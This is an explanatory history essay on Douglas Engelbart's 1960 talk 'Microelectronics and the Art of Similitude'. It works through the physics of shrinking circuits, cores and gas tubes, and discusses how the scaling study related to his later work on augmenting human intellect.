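# Douglas Engelbart's 1960 Talk "Microelectronics and the Art of Similitude"

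## How Engelbart came to study the size of electronic parts, 1957 to 1960

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the talk "Microelectronics and the Art of Similitude" in February 1960 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in Philadelphia. It was about how shrinking changes electronic components, which are the individual working parts of a circuit, such as transistors, resistors and magnetic cores. Similitude is the engineering study of how a thing's behaviour changes when its size changes but its shape stays the same.

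Engelbart (1925–2013) was then working on computer hardware at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. He is far better known for his later work on the computer mouse and for a 1968 demonstration of interactive computing. Some writers have treated his talk as a forerunner of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore of the semiconductor firm Fairchild published that observation in 1965.

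### Electronics in 1959

A transistor is a piece of semiconductor, usually germanium or silicon, in which a small electrical signal controls a larger current. It can amplify a signal or act as a switch. Bell Laboratories unveiled it in 1948, and over the next decade it began to displace the vacuum tube, which did the same work with a heated filament in a glass bulb. Computers used magnetic cores for memory. These were small rings of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. A pulse of current through a wire magnetises the ring in one of two directions, and the ring keeps that direction when the power goes off, so it stores one binary digit.

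Good transistors were still hard to make. In *No Exponential is Forever*, a talk for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Gordon Moore showed a one-inch wafer from about 1959. It had room for about 200 transistors, of which perhaps 10% worked if the makers were lucky. Each working transistor went into its own case with wire leads, and workers at an equipment factory then soldered those leads to resistors, capacitors and other transistors.

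That was tolerable in a radio, but in a computer with many thousands of components the labour was expensive and the joints made the whole machine less reliable. Suppose each joint has one chance in 100,000 of failing in a given month. A radio with 100 joints has a 99.9% chance of getting through the month without a failure, but a machine with 100,000 joints has only about a 37% chance. In *Microelectronics*, an editorial in the February issue of *Radio-Electronics*, Hugo Gernsback (1960) called soldering a "technical barbarism". He expected very small circuits to eliminate it, along with the "intermittents", faults that come and go, that had troubled repairmen for generations.

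The armed forces had the strongest reasons to fund a solution, since nobody can re-solder a joint in a missile or a satellite. Horton and Smith (1959) wrote *Survey of Microminiaturization of Electronic Equipment* for the Air Force's ballistic missile division and found about 150 firms working on the problem. Smaller circuits would have fewer interconnections, withstand shock and vibration better, and leave room for complete standby systems in the space that a single system then filled. Horton and Smith accepted that such circuits would be almost impossible to repair. They expected users to throw failed units away, but thought the circuits' longer life would make up for most of the loss.

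The firms disagreed about how to build small, and the methods differed enormously in how much they could pack into a cubic foot:

| Method | Construction | Components per cubic foot |
|---|---|---|
| Existing "subminiature" equipment | Separate small components | 25,000 to 35,000 |
| High-density packaging | Ordinary small components, stacked closely and welded to nickel ribbon | Up to 260,000 |
| Micromodule | Components on wafers 0.3 inch square, stacked and sealed in a small block | 600,000 in experimental equipment |
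| Two-dimensional circuit | Thin films on one wafer, with uncased transistors glued into recesses | Several million, in theory |
| Solid circuit | A whole circuit in one bar of silicon or germanium | 30 million, before any wiring between circuits |

These figures from Horton and Smith include both results and hopes, and the largest one does not count the wiring that a working machine would need. The largest effort at the time was the micromodule, which about two dozen companies were working on for the Army Signal Corps.

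The solid circuit is now called an integrated circuit, and its components are made together on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had built the first in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to make the idea practical. One of Fairchild's earliest used four transistors and six resistors to form a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one binary digit. Customers were slow to buy. Moore recalled that circuit designers disliked having a supplier do their job, and reliability engineers objected that they could no longer test each transistor individually.

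The physicist Richard Feynman also took up the question of size, in a talk at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959 called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He argued that the laws of physics allowed vastly smaller machines and computers, and he imagined wires only 10 or 100 atoms across. He also warned that tiny machines would behave differently from large ones, because weight would hardly matter and the attraction between molecules would make their parts stick together. Engelbart came across Feynman's ideas at some point, since the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Douglas C. Engelbart Papers* lists a 1960 folder on microelectronics with articles by Javitz, Feynman and Engelbart. But Engelbart was already writing about the subject by the spring of 1959, so Feynman cannot have led him to it.

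### From gas tubes to magnetic cores

Engelbart began studying the size of electronic parts after a business failure. He had been a radar technician in the Navy and had decided in 1951 to work on computers that would help people think. His daughter Christina Engelbart, in *A Lifetime Pursuit*, records that he earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 1955 and half a dozen patents on gas-discharge devices. These devices contain a gas that conducts and glows once the voltage is high enough, then stays lit at a somewhat lower voltage. The lit and unlit states can represent one and zero. With three partners and some outside money, he tried to build a company, Digital Techniques, on the patents. Its first product was to be a shift register, a row of cells that moves a pattern of digits one place along at every pulse. The partners also considered making advertising signs with moving lights.

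By 1957 Engelbart and his colleagues were alarmed by the transistor. In an interview thirty years later, the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he remembered that the price of an experimental transistor had fallen from $75 to $30 in a year, and that a price of $10 was promised. The early ones sometimes failed within hours. He gave round numbers from memory and did not name a model or a seller, so they are better evidence of what worried him than of market prices. His worry was justified, because transistors did become much cheaper. Moore recalled that around 1960 engineers at Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, thought a transistor might eventually cost about 60 cents to build, and even that estimate proved far too high. Engelbart also saw that the military and businesses would spend heavily on solid-state devices, and that his small firm could not match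 them.

His backers wanted an outside opinion, and he suggested SRI. A team visited the laboratory and reported that the gas devices were interesting but could not compete with solid-state ones as an investment. Engelbart named Jack Bialik and Milton Adams as two of its members. A 1957 study in his papers, "An Application Study for a New Type of Gas Tube", is very probably their report, since MouseSite's *Engelbart Finding Aid*, a catalogue of the early boxes at Stanford, lists it as SRI Project E-2060. The backers withdrew because of the team's forecast, which Engelbart thought was right. They parted on good terms and left the partners the laboratory equipment.

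The partners consulted for the Marchant calculator company for a while. Engelbart slept badly, concluded that a company would permanently take up all his time, and left. He ruled out a university post because junior staff had to do research that their departments already approved of. SRI did research under contract, and he reasoned that by working there he could ask almost anybody in the world for money.

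SRI's large project to build a banking computer for the Bank of America was winding down, and Engelbart waited three months or more for an answer about a job there. A day after he arrived in 1957, people were talking about layoffs. One of the people he consulted had advised him to keep quiet about augmentation, his name for raising people's ability to handle complex problems by improving their tools, methods, language and training together. So he looked for ordinary work that would justify his salary.

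Engelbart joined the group of Hewitt Crane, who was building logic circuits out of magnetic material alone. Crane's multi-aperture device was a piece of ferrite with one large hole and several small ones around the edge. Pulses of current could set a digit in it and move that digit to the next device, with no amplifier between them. A manager gave Engelbart the group's reports before he met its members. He drew an equivalent circuit, a simplified diagram with the same electrical behaviour, and began to wonder why the extra holes were necessary. Two sizes of plain core seemed to do the same job. He took the idea straight to management because it might be a separate invention with a separate sponsor, and he felt uneasy for years about how that had looked to his new colleagues.

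The idea proved sound. Preprints of his paper "A New Magnetic Logic System Using Simple Cores" date from December 1958, patents followed, and Crane got him invited to specialist meetings on computer devices. Within a couple of years, he told the Stanford Oral History Project, he was well established in the field, and "then I got interested in that scaling effect." Scaling means making every dimension of a device larger or smaller by the same factor. He gave the interviewers no reason for the new interest, but by then he had worked with glowing gas and with ferrite, and had watched semiconductors displace the gas devices. It was natural for him to ask how useful each technology would be if made much smaller.

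### The scaling study and its texts

In an earlier interview, Stanford University's *Douglas Engelbart* (1986), Engelbart said he had started learning about "quantitative scale changes" in a study of the philosophy of logic realization (roughly, the ways physical devices can carry out logical operations). The study was SRI Project 2821. Christina Engelbart has gone through the folders and posted notes on them on Hypothesis, a web annotation service. According to her notes, the project's second progress report covers July to October 1959, so work probably began that spring. These dates fit Douglas Engelbart's recollection, as do his handwritten notes on scaling, dated 26 April, and an abstract from the same month titled "A Study in Dimensional Scaling as applied to Electronic-Device Microminiaturization".

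It is less clear who paid for Project 2821, because neither archive list gives a sponsor. The best clue is a proposal from December 1960, in which Engelbart asked the Air Force Office of Scientific Research to extend an existing contract to cover his augmentation work. That office was evidently already paying for some of his work, and the charges for Project 2821 run from 1959 to 1961. The same contract may well have funded the project, but nothing in the lists connects the contract number to it.

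His daughter also writes in her notes that he studied the size of electronic parts to satisfy himself that digital technology was bound to shrink, and so become cheap and widespread. Her account is a later one, and the titles from 1959 concern only devices.

The paper is dated both 1959 and 1960 because it exists in more than one text. The earliest texts under the final title are an abstract from 1959, in box 5, folder 6 of the Stanford papers, and a text in box 10, folder 39, that Christina Engelbart dates to October of that year. An undated first draft on scaling is two folders away from the October text. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Publications (Summary)* also dates the paper to 1959 and lists it with reports and proposals, not published articles. The later texts are notes for a talk, from February 1960, and the version on pages 76 and 77 of the conference's printed digest.

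The October 1959 text and the 1960 talk are best understood as one piece of Engelbart's work. A gap of four months is normal for this conference. The call for papers for the 1994 meeting asked for summaries by September and final versions by November. Smith and Fujino write in *ISSCC Over the Decades* that the conference digest prints a summary, and that a fuller paper usually appears elsewhere, mostly within a year. If the organisers of 1960 kept a similar calendar, the October text could be the manuscript of the digest summary. It could also be a longer paper that never reached a journal. People wanted copies of some version, because a whole folder from 1960 holds requests for his "scaling paper". The catalogues give no page count for the October text, so someone would have to compare it with the digest to settle the question.

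The digest version is easier to get because it is in the online library of the IEEE, the engineers' institute that now runs the conference. The 1959 texts are in Stanford's Special Collections, where staff need 36 hours' notice to fetch a box from storage, according to the Online Archive of California's *Engelbart papers* record.

### The conference in Philadelphia

The conference where Engelbart spoke was already well established. ISSCC's *The Origins of the Conference*, a history by former conference chair David Pricer, traces it to February 1954, when 601 people came to hear papers on transistor circuits from six organisations. The Institute of Radio Engineers, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers and the University of Pennsylvania sponsored that first meeting, which lasted two and a half days and allowed no exhibits or social hour. The fiftieth conference met in 2003, so the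 1960 conference was the seventh.

A newspaper account of Engelbart's talk wrongly calls the 1960 meeting "inaugural", though it was very probably the first under the present name. The organisers changed the title almost every year until, according to *50 Years of ISSCC history* (2003), they settled on "International" in 1960. Engelbart's folder from the year before is labelled simply "1959 Solid-State Circuits Conference".

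Engelbart already knew the conference. His paper on simple cores had appeared in a conference digest in February 1959, the month of that year's meeting, and he kept notes from the event. He also kept papers from subcommittee 4.10 of the Institute of Radio Engineers, which had supplied most of the original programme committee. Pricer describes 4.10 as a standards committee that never intended to write a standard. It admitted at most one member from each company, supposedly so that employers would not find out what the members were discussing.

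"Solid-state" seemed for a time to mean anything without a vacuum tube, and early meetings included talks on magnetic films, supercold circuits and even pneumatic circuits. Electronic Design's *Designers Scrutinize Solid-State Circuits, Devices*, a report on the 1961 meeting, remarked on the frankness of the evening discussions and listed microminiaturization among the subjects scrutinized. While most speakers came to defend a particular device or circuit, Engelbart raised a question that applied to all of them.

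## What the talk argued: how components change as they shrink

Engelbart asked how scaling changes an electronic device if its materials stay the same, and answered in two pages of the conference digest. Almost fifty years later, he described the argument again in conversations that Landau and Clegg (2009) published as *The Engelbart Hypothesis*. Those conversations and his daughter's notes on his archive support only an outline of the argument. Neither source includes any equations from the paper, the devices he used as examples or the limits he set.

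Engelbart remembered two main findings. One was that smaller things work faster. The other was that some properties of a device change with its length, some with its area and some with its volume, so shrinking it upsets the balance between them and new phenomena appear. He was 84 when the book came out, and his memory for dates was imprecise. He puts the start of his work on augmentation some months after December 1950, and a page later in "the early spring of 1950". But his outline of the findings fits the title of his April 1959 abstract, which describes a study in "dimensional scaling", so it is probably right, though incomplete.

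### Model wings and giants

Engelbart traced the idea to his first job, as an electrical engineer at Ames Laboratory, a government aeronautics centre in Mountain View, California. There he noticed a model wing in a wind tunnel, one fiftieth the size of the real one, and asked an Air Force officer how anybody could learn about the real wing from it. The officer told him there was a special science for this, called dimensional analysis. Years later, at SRI, Engelbart remembered the conversation and began his study.

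Wings show why similitude is difficult. Air flows around a model wing in the same pattern as around the full-size one if speed times length times air density, divided by viscosity, is the same for both. In a model at one fiftieth scale, the other quantities must therefore make up a factor of fifty. Blowing the air fifty times as fast would not work, because a wing meant for 100 metres per second would need air at 5,000 metres per second, far above the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. Engineers can instead compress the air, build a larger model, or accept a mismatch and correct for it.

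Engelbart told Landau and Clegg that he liked to ask visitors what would happen if everyone and everything in the room became ten times larger. Most thought nothing would change because everything would still be in proportion, but each person would weigh 1,000 times as much and be only 100 times as strong, and the chairs would break. He did not connect this question with his 1960 audience.

If a person became ten times as large in every dimension, their weight would rise by a factor of 1,000, in proportion to volume, but the strength of their muscles and bones would rise only by a factor of 100, in proportion to cross-sectional area. Someone 1.75 metres tall who weighs 70 kilograms would become a giant of 17.5 metres and 70 tonnes, and every square centimetre of leg bone would carry ten times its former load. To bring the load back to normal, the legs would need 1,000 times their original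 cross-section, which would make them about 32 times as thick instead of 10. A workable giant would therefore need much thicker legs for its height than a person has.

Engelbart also imagined the opposite change, a person shrunk to the size of a mosquito. This person would struggle to break the surface of a puddle to drink, and once wet might never get free of the water. A person 300 times shorter would be about 6 millimetres tall and weigh 27 million times less. The pull of surface tension, which people don't notice in the bath, depends on the length of the line where water meets skin, so it would fall only 300 times. Relative to the person's weight, it would be 90,000 times as strong.

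Engelbart drew a general principle from such cases: changing the size of a complex system at first seems only to change quantities, but past a certain point the system behaves differently. A designer can treat a five-foot creature and a six-foot creature alike, but a one-inch creature needs a different design.

### Resistance, capacitance and delay

The same reasoning works for circuits. The derivations below are standard physics, added as explanation, and Engelbart may have chosen other cases and numbers. If an engineer divides every length by a scale factor *k*, every area falls by a factor of *k*² and every volume by a factor of *k*³.

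A wire's resistance is proportional to its length and inversely proportional to its cross-section. Shrinking the wire divides its length by *k* and its cross-section by *k*², which multiplies its resistance by *k*. A copper wire 1 centimetre long and 0.1 millimetre thick has a resistance of about 0.02 ohm, and a copy at one tenth of the size has about 0.2 ohm.

A capacitor stores charge on two plates separated by an insulator. Its capacitance is proportional to the area of the plates and inversely proportional to the gap between them. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of *k*, the area shrinks by a factor of *k*² and the gap by a factor of *k*, so the capacitance shrinks by a factor of *k*.

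A circuit often has to charge a capacitance through a resistance before it can pass on a signal, and the time this takes is proportional to the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. When the components shrink by a factor of *k*, resistance rises by *k* and capacitance falls by *k*, so the delay stays the same. For example, a 1,000-ohm resistor and a 100-picofarad capacitor give a delay of about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). At one tenth of the size, they become 10,000 ohms and 10 picofarads, and the delay is still 100 nanoseconds. To gain speed, the designer has to change something besides size, for instance by making the small resistor from a better conductor so that it stays at 1,000 ohms, which cuts the delay to 10 nanoseconds.

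The result is worse if the designer fills the saved space with more components and keeps the machine the same size. A wire across the machine then stays the same length while its cross-section shrinks by a factor of *k*². Its resistance rises by the same factor, but its capacitance hardly changes because its width and its distance from its neighbours shrink together. A wire one tenth as thick therefore has a delay 100 times as long.

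Other delays do shrink. An electrical signal travels along a cable at roughly 20 centimetres per nanosecond whatever the size of the machine, so a path of 2 metres takes 10 nanoseconds and a path of 20 centimetres takes one. Transistors of the kind common in 1959 gain even more. Electric charge has to diffuse across the base, a thin layer in the middle of the transistor, by the same random motion that spreads ink through water. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance, so crossing 10 micrometres of silicon takes around 20 nanoseconds and crossing 1 micrometre takes around 0.2. Engelbart's recollection that everything speeds up as it shrinks fairly describes transistors and signal paths, but not every part of a circuit.

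### Voltage

An engineer who shrinks a device also has to decide whether to lower the voltage. The electric field in an insulator or a semiconductor is the voltage divided by the distance across it, so if the device shrinks by a factor of *k* and the voltage stays the same, the field rises by a factor of *k*. Five volts across 10 micrometres of silicon produces a field of 5,000 volts per centimetre, which is harmless. Across 0.1 micrometre, the field is 500,000 volts per centimetre, and silicon breaks down at around 300,000. The device would still work at one tenth of its original size but fail at one hundredth.

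The engineer can avoid this by lowering the voltage by the same factor as the lengths. This is the basis of constant-field scaling, a rule from a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and his colleagues. The paper caught the industry's attention, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. But the voltage can only go so low, because the random thermal motion of electrons does not weaken as the device shrinks, and a signal must stay well above the noise it creates.

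### A magnetic core at one tenth of the size

Magnetic cores are a good test because Engelbart knew them well. The Doug Engelbart Institute credits him with a dozen patents in his first two years at SRI, when he worked on magnetic components, the basic behaviour of digital devices and the potential of miniaturisation.

A ferrite core with a straight wire through its hole switches when the magnetic field around the wire passes a threshold. This threshold depends on the ferrite, not on the size of the core. The field at a given distance from the wire is proportional to the current divided by that distance. In a core one tenth the size, the ferrite is ten times closer to the wire, so a tenth of the current is enough to switch it.

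This brings gains, but it also has a drawback in the wire. The table gives round figures of about the right size for 1959, for a copper wire with 1 millimetre of its length inside the original core.

| Quantity | Original | One tenth of the size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ring | 0.5 mm | 0.05 mm | ÷ 10 |
| Thickness of the wire | 0.1 mm | 0.01 mm | ÷ 10 |
| Current needed to switch | 0.5 A | 0.05 A | ÷ 10 |
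| Current per square millimetre of wire | 64 A | 640 A | × 10 |
| Total heat in the wire during the pulse | 0.54 mW | 0.054 mW | ÷ 10 |
| Heat per cubic millimetre of wire | 0.07 W | 7 W | × 100 |
| Heat per square millimetre of wire surface | 1.7 mW | 17 mW | × 10 |

The current falls to a tenth but the wire's cross-section falls to a hundredth, so the current is ten times as dense. The heat generated in each cubic millimetre is proportional to the square of that density, so it rises a hundredfold. Because the wire has only a thousandth of its former volume, its total heat falls to a tenth. But its surface area falls to a hundredth, so each square millimetre must shed ten times as much heat.

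Whether the small core overheats depends on what surrounds it. If the whole memory shrinks by ten, heat also has a tenth of the distance to travel to the outside. The shorter path offsets the greater flow, so the temperature rises no further than before. But hardly anyone wanted to leave the freed space empty. If the designer fills it with 1,000 times as many cores as the original memory held and pulses them all as often as before, the block gives off 100 times as much heat through the same outer surface. This would have mattered to the firms that Horton and Smith surveyed, because they were competing to fit more components into a cubic foot.

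A smaller core also produces a weaker signal. To read a core, a memory circuit switches it and detects the voltage that the changing magnetism produces in a second wire. That voltage depends on how much the magnetism changes and how fast. The amount is proportional to the ferrite's cross-section, so it falls a hundredfold. The speed stays the same because it depends on the field, and the smaller current was chosen to keep the field the same. The signal therefore drops from 40 millivolts to 0.4 millivolts. Keeping the current at half an ampere would make the core switch faster, but the total heat in the wire would then rise tenfold instead of falling tenfold.

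A weak signal is a nuisance in a memory with good amplifiers, but it could stop the all-magnetic circuits of Hewitt Crane's group from working, because in those circuits one piece of ferrite had to drive the next directly through a wire. Suppose the connecting wire is 1 centimetre long at full size. Pushing half an ampere through it takes about 11 millivolts, and the core supplies 40. At one tenth of the size, the wire has ten times the resistance and carries a tenth of the current, so it still takes 11 millivolts, but the core supplies only 0.4. With these figures, the circuit stops working at about half its original size. To make it smaller, the designer would have to use thicker wire, drive the cores harder or add amplifiers, and with amplifiers the circuit would no longer be all-magnetic. This is the kind of change from quantity to quality that Engelbart described to Landau and Clegg,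 though there is no evidence that he used this example in Philadelphia.

The gas-discharge devices of Engelbart's failed company shrink badly for a different reason. Whether a gas conducts at a given voltage depends on its pressure multiplied by the gap between the electrodes. If an engineer makes a tube ten times smaller in every dimension and fills it at ten times the pressure, it will light at the same voltage and carry the same current, but it will also produce the same total heat from a hundredth of the surface area. The engineer cannot lower the voltage very far, because every gas has a minimum, typically a few hundred volts, below which no gap will light. The transistor had the most to gain from being small of the three technologies Engelbart had met by 1959, because it works on a few volts and its speed increases with the inverse square of the distance across its base.

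### Analysis or forecast

These calculations show what would follow if somebody built a smaller device, but they don't predict whether anybody will, when, or at what price. Engelbart described the study in similarly conditional terms, telling Landau and Clegg that he had been "studying what happens if you make things smaller and smaller". He mentioned speed in that description, but not heat or cost.

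So it would be too generous to credit the paper with predicting that parts would become faster, cooler and cheaper. Speed has the best support, since Engelbart remembered it as a result. The claim that parts would run cooler is physically doubtful without added conditions. A smaller part usually gives off less heat in total but more per unit of surface area, and a machine packed with such parts can run much hotter than the one it replaces.

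Nobody could predict from similitude alone what smaller transistors would cost, because that also depended on whether manufacturers could prevent defects. Moore's wafer had room for 200 transistors, and would have had room for 20,000 if each were a tenth as long and wide. If processing the wafer cost the same, each transistor would then cost a hundredth as much. But a speck of dust that leaves a large transistor unharmed can ruin a small one, and most of the large ones already failed.

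The strongest evidence that the talk forecast smaller components is Christina Engelbart's note on Hypothesis that her father wanted to be sure digital technology would shrink. But the note describes his motive, which doesn't show that the paper reached that conclusion. He could have concluded from the scaling argument that transistors would keep working, and improve, well below their size at the time. To conclude that they would actually shrink, he also needed to believe that somebody would pay for the work and find a way to do it.

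He had reasons to believe both. Well-funded solid-state devices had already driven him out of the gas-tube business, and he kept up with manufacturing methods. The Online Archive of California lists among his papers K. R. Shoulders's "Electronic Micromachining Techniques" of October 1958 and, between two folders of notes from around the time of the talk, a Fairchild paper called "Solid State Micrologic Elements". Most likely, Engelbart's paper analysed what shrinking would do to electronic devices, and he concluded for himself, from that analysis and what he knew of the industry, that computers would become small and cheap.

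## What the talk did to his plans for augmentation, 1960 to 1968

Engelbart chose augmentation as his life's work eight years before he studied the size of components, so scaling cannot have given him the idea. *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, his 1986 retrospective paper, dates the decision to early 1951. He had spent months of spare time looking for a career that would do the most good. It struck him that humanity's problems were becoming both more complex and more urgent, and that people's ability to cope was not keeping up. Then he pictured himself using a computer to work on text and diagrams at a large screen, like those on the radar consoles he had serviced in the Navy. Within months he left Ames for graduate school at Berkeley, where Paul Morton's group was building a computer.

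This is Engelbart's recollection, but he told the story consistently. Howard Rheingold (1985) also dates Engelbart's first thoughts about words and images on radar screens to Harry Truman's presidency, which ended in January 1953.

Engelbart admitted in 1986 that in 1951 he had not understood the economics. He originally pictured several people at consoles connected to one expensive computer. Evidence that components would become small and cheap could have made his aim look much more practical, though it would not have changed the aim itself.

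It is harder to judge whether scaling also explains when he started. He recalled that in "1959 or so", the year of the scaling study, he first sat down to ask how augmentation would really work. But he had other reasons to begin then. He told Landau and Clegg that he raised the subject at SRI only after his patents had given him good standing there, and that his managers then let him spend part of his time on it.

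The money may also have come later than he remembered. He wrote in 1986 that a small Air Force grant had supported him from 1959. But in *Program On Human Effectiveness*, a funding proposal from December 1961, he dated the Air Force's help with augmentation to March 1961 (Engelbart, 1961). That date fits his request of December 1960 to extend an existing contract, so the earlier money probably paid for other work.

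### A computer for one person

If scaling did strengthen his confidence, it most likely did so by persuading him that computers would become cheap enough for one person to use. His best-known statement on this is another recollection, in the 1986 paper, where he contrasted a longer-lasting pen, which would change people's work only slightly, with "the kind of digital technology that was predictable, even in 1960", which could change nearly all of it. He did not explain there why the technology had been predictable.

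Engelbart had used the same word at the time, so his later account was not simply hindsight. In the December 1961 proposal, he wrote of a "tremendous rate of development" in information technology and the "predictable widespread utilization of sophisticated equipment". This expectation was one of his reasons for starting with the best equipment available, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $500,000. Presumably he thought methods developed on rare machines would be useful to many people once such machines were common.

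He had made a broader case that April in a letter to the trade magazine *Electronics*. *Computers and the Challenges of Man* (Engelbart, 1961) described a future in which people would draw computing power from a wall socket, like electricity, or buy small computers of their own. He compared computers with engines, which had first driven ships and trains that ran to a schedule, and later drove cars, fork-lifts and bulldozers that individuals controlled. He thought an engine builder of 1861 would not have believed that ordinary people could learn to drive in heavy traffic, or that ordinary communities would pay for the roads.

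The letter is good evidence that, within about a year of his talk, Engelbart expected personal computing, but weaker evidence that scaling was the reason. His readers were electronics engineers, who would have followed an argument about the size of components, but he gave them a historical analogy without physics or prices. He also suggested that people might one day buy their own nuclear generators, so the letter was hardly a careful forecast.

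Engelbart's best-known work from the period, a report to the Air Force on how to approach augmentation, does include prices. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) put the cost of a computer-driven display at $20,000 to $60,000. A special typewriter that could exchange text with a computer cost only $3,000 to $4,000, but it could not quickly rearrange text it had already printed. In 1986 he explained that he had chosen displays anyway because people had a great deal to learn about using them, and by the time they had, "the prices would be down considerably". He had also written in the 1962 report that display prices should fall "quite drastically" because of better technology and a larger market. Scaling could reduce only part of the cost, because the circuits behind a screen can shrink but the screen itself has to stay large enough to read.

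Engelbart reasoned similarly about index cards. For eight years he had kept his notes on cards with notched edges, which he sorted with a needle, and he had worked out how a machine might link one card to another in about three seconds. But he expected electronic equipment to overtake such a machine by the time people had developed good ways to use the machine.

The prices Engelbart gave for computer storage show how far costs still had to fall. The last column of the table lists each price multiplied by 3,000, roughly the number of characters on a full typed page.

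| Storage in 1962 | Typical time to reach an item | Price per character | Price per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast working memory | 2 to 10 millionths of a second | $0.60 to $1.50 | $1,800 to $4,500 |
| Magnetic drum | One thirtieth of a second | 5 cents | $150 |
| Magnetic discs | One tenth of a second | One seventh of a cent | About $4.30 |
| Magnetic tape, 20 reels | A minute or two, plus time to fetch the reel | One thirtieth of a cent | $1 |

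Engelbart thought significant advances in storage were very likely within ten years, because demand was driving research. Here too he argued from economics rather than the effects of size. He combined small size and low price in a thought experiment about a portable dictionary machine, "small and light enough to be carried on the person". But he was asking how vocabulary and schooling might have developed if an earlier generation had invented one, not predicting that anyone would.

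In April 1966, Robert Cowen reported in *The Christian Science Monitor* that Engelbart said the costs of using computers were "falling fast", according to a sentence quoted in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Press Archive*. This is Cowen's paraphrase, and it describes a fall already under way, so it cannot show that Engelbart had foreseen one in 1960.

Engelbart also knew that time sharing could give each person the use of a computer without cheap components. In time sharing, one machine switches between its users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. He noted in 1962 that many requests would need only a few thousandths of a second of computing. Someone who makes a five-millisecond request every five seconds uses only a thousandth of the machine's time.

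Not everyone who believed in rapid progress turned to augmentation. In the Stanford oral history *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 2* (Adams and Lowood, 1987), Engelbart recalled approaching Allen Newell's artificial intelligence group, who saw no need for special tools if machines were going to be smart.

### The machines he actually had

In 1963 a computer for one person was still a luxury. That year J. C. R. Licklider of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave Engelbart his first substantial funding, on condition that he use a large computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of kilometres away. To connect to it, Engelbart's team bought Control Data Corporation's CDC 160A, the only suitable small computer they knew of.

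The CDC 160A cost well over $100,000 and took about 6 millionths of a second per instruction. Its memory held about 8,000 words of 12 bits each, enough for about 16,000 six-bit characters, or five or six typed pages. The program had to fit in the same space. Engelbart told Adams and Lowood that the machine was much slower than an Apple II, a home computer that went on sale in 1977, and had far less memory.

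When the group began using the machine as a standalone computer, it had no disk and at first no magnetic tape. Users saved their work on punched paper tape, and after a crash they had to reload both the program and their last saved text from tape. To save room on the small display, the group broke words wherever a line ran out. Licklider saw this on a visit and refused to believe it was deliberate.

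The project nearly ended because computers were so expensive. After its unproductive first year, Licklider offered less than Engelbart needed to pay for both a small staff and a machine. Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters, made up the difference with $80,000. Engelbart was right that computers would become cheap, but it did not happen soon enough to prevent this shortfall.

By 1968 Engelbart had a workstation in his office and his laboratory had six to ten more, all sharing one computer, an SDS 940. Two bulky display generators, built with vacuum tubes, drew text and diagrams on 5-inch screens. A video camera in front of each screen sent the picture to a monitor on a desk. Keeping the generators running took one and a half people. Eight years after the talk in Philadelphia, Engelbart's group had personal use of a computer because government agencies paid for it and the members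 shared it.

### Snails, cats and a brick

Engelbart had drawn from giants the principle that a big enough change of size becomes a change of kind, and he also applied it to people and organisations. He told Landau and Clegg that rapid change of scale was "a cornerstone of the Augmentation framework". This is his most direct statement connecting the study to his later work, but he made it about fifty years afterwards.

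Engelbart's 1986 paper uses an image to express much the same idea. An organisation with the right tools and methods would gain such new senses, speed and coordination that it would be a new species, a cat, rather than just "a bigger and faster snail". Yet he also wrote that his belief in such large gains was an "intuitive conviction" he had held for over thirty years, since before the scaling study. Scaling was therefore not the source of this conviction, but it seems to have given him a way to explain it, and perhaps more faith in it.

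In the 1960s Engelbart gave different accounts of how large a gain he expected. In the 1962 report he saw no reason why people's intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as their mobility had "since horseback and sailboat days". That would be a change of kind as well as speed, because cars and aeroplanes let people live differently. But the *Santa Ynez Valley Monitor* of 2 January 1969, in a quotation reprinted in the *Press Archive*, quoted him as hoping to help people do better "perhaps by as much as 20 percent". He may have chosen a modest figure for a local newspaper, but a 20% gain would only make people somewhat faster at what they already did.

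A small experiment in the 1962 report is the best evidence from the time that Engelbart applied ideas about scale to people. He asked readers to imagine intelligent beings whose muscles and materials were "so scaled" that their handiest writing tool was as awkward as a brick would be for humans. He and his colleagues then tied a pencil to a brick, wrote a passage with it, and compared the result with ordinary handwriting and typing. The brick made writing slower and less precise, anybody in a hurry had to write larger, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained arm.

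His giants would have a milder version of this problem, since a pencil enlarged along with them would feel ten times as heavy as ours do to us. Engelbart made a similar point in 1986, when he called it "happenstance" that the scale of our bodies and tools lets us write as fast as we do.

In 1962, however, he used the brick mainly to support a claim about language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart proposed a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis" that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads, such as pens and paper, affect how their language and thinking develop. If writing had always been as hard as it is with a brick, he argued, governments and businesses would have kept different records, fewer people would have worked out long arguments on paper, and written symbols would have become more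 economical.

The experiment supports only the beginning of this argument, the obvious point that a clumsy tool makes writing slow and tiring. A few lines of scrawl cannot show what centuries of slow writing would do to a civilisation. Engelbart claimed only that the experiment gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support. He had first tried to imagine the effects of making symbols easier to handle, but found it simpler to test the effects of making them harder.

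### Changing tools, methods and training together

The examples of the brick and the giants both suggest that a large change to one part of a working system requires changes to the rest. Engelbart applied this idea when he defined the unit he wanted to improve, the H-LAM/T system, as a human together with the language, artifacts (physical tools) and methodology in which that person is trained. A better machine would achieve little if its user kept thinking and working as before.

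He used an imaginary typewriter with a pen-shaped reader to explain how one improvement leads to others. When the user ran the reader over a line of typed text, the machine would type the line again. At first this would only save some copying. But a writer who could copy so easily might put down thoughts in any order and assemble a new draft from pieces of the old one. Once drafts were this easy to produce, it would be worth keeping special files of reusable material, and the writer would need new habits and new terms to manage them. Some of the new methods would then make further changes to the machine worthwhile.

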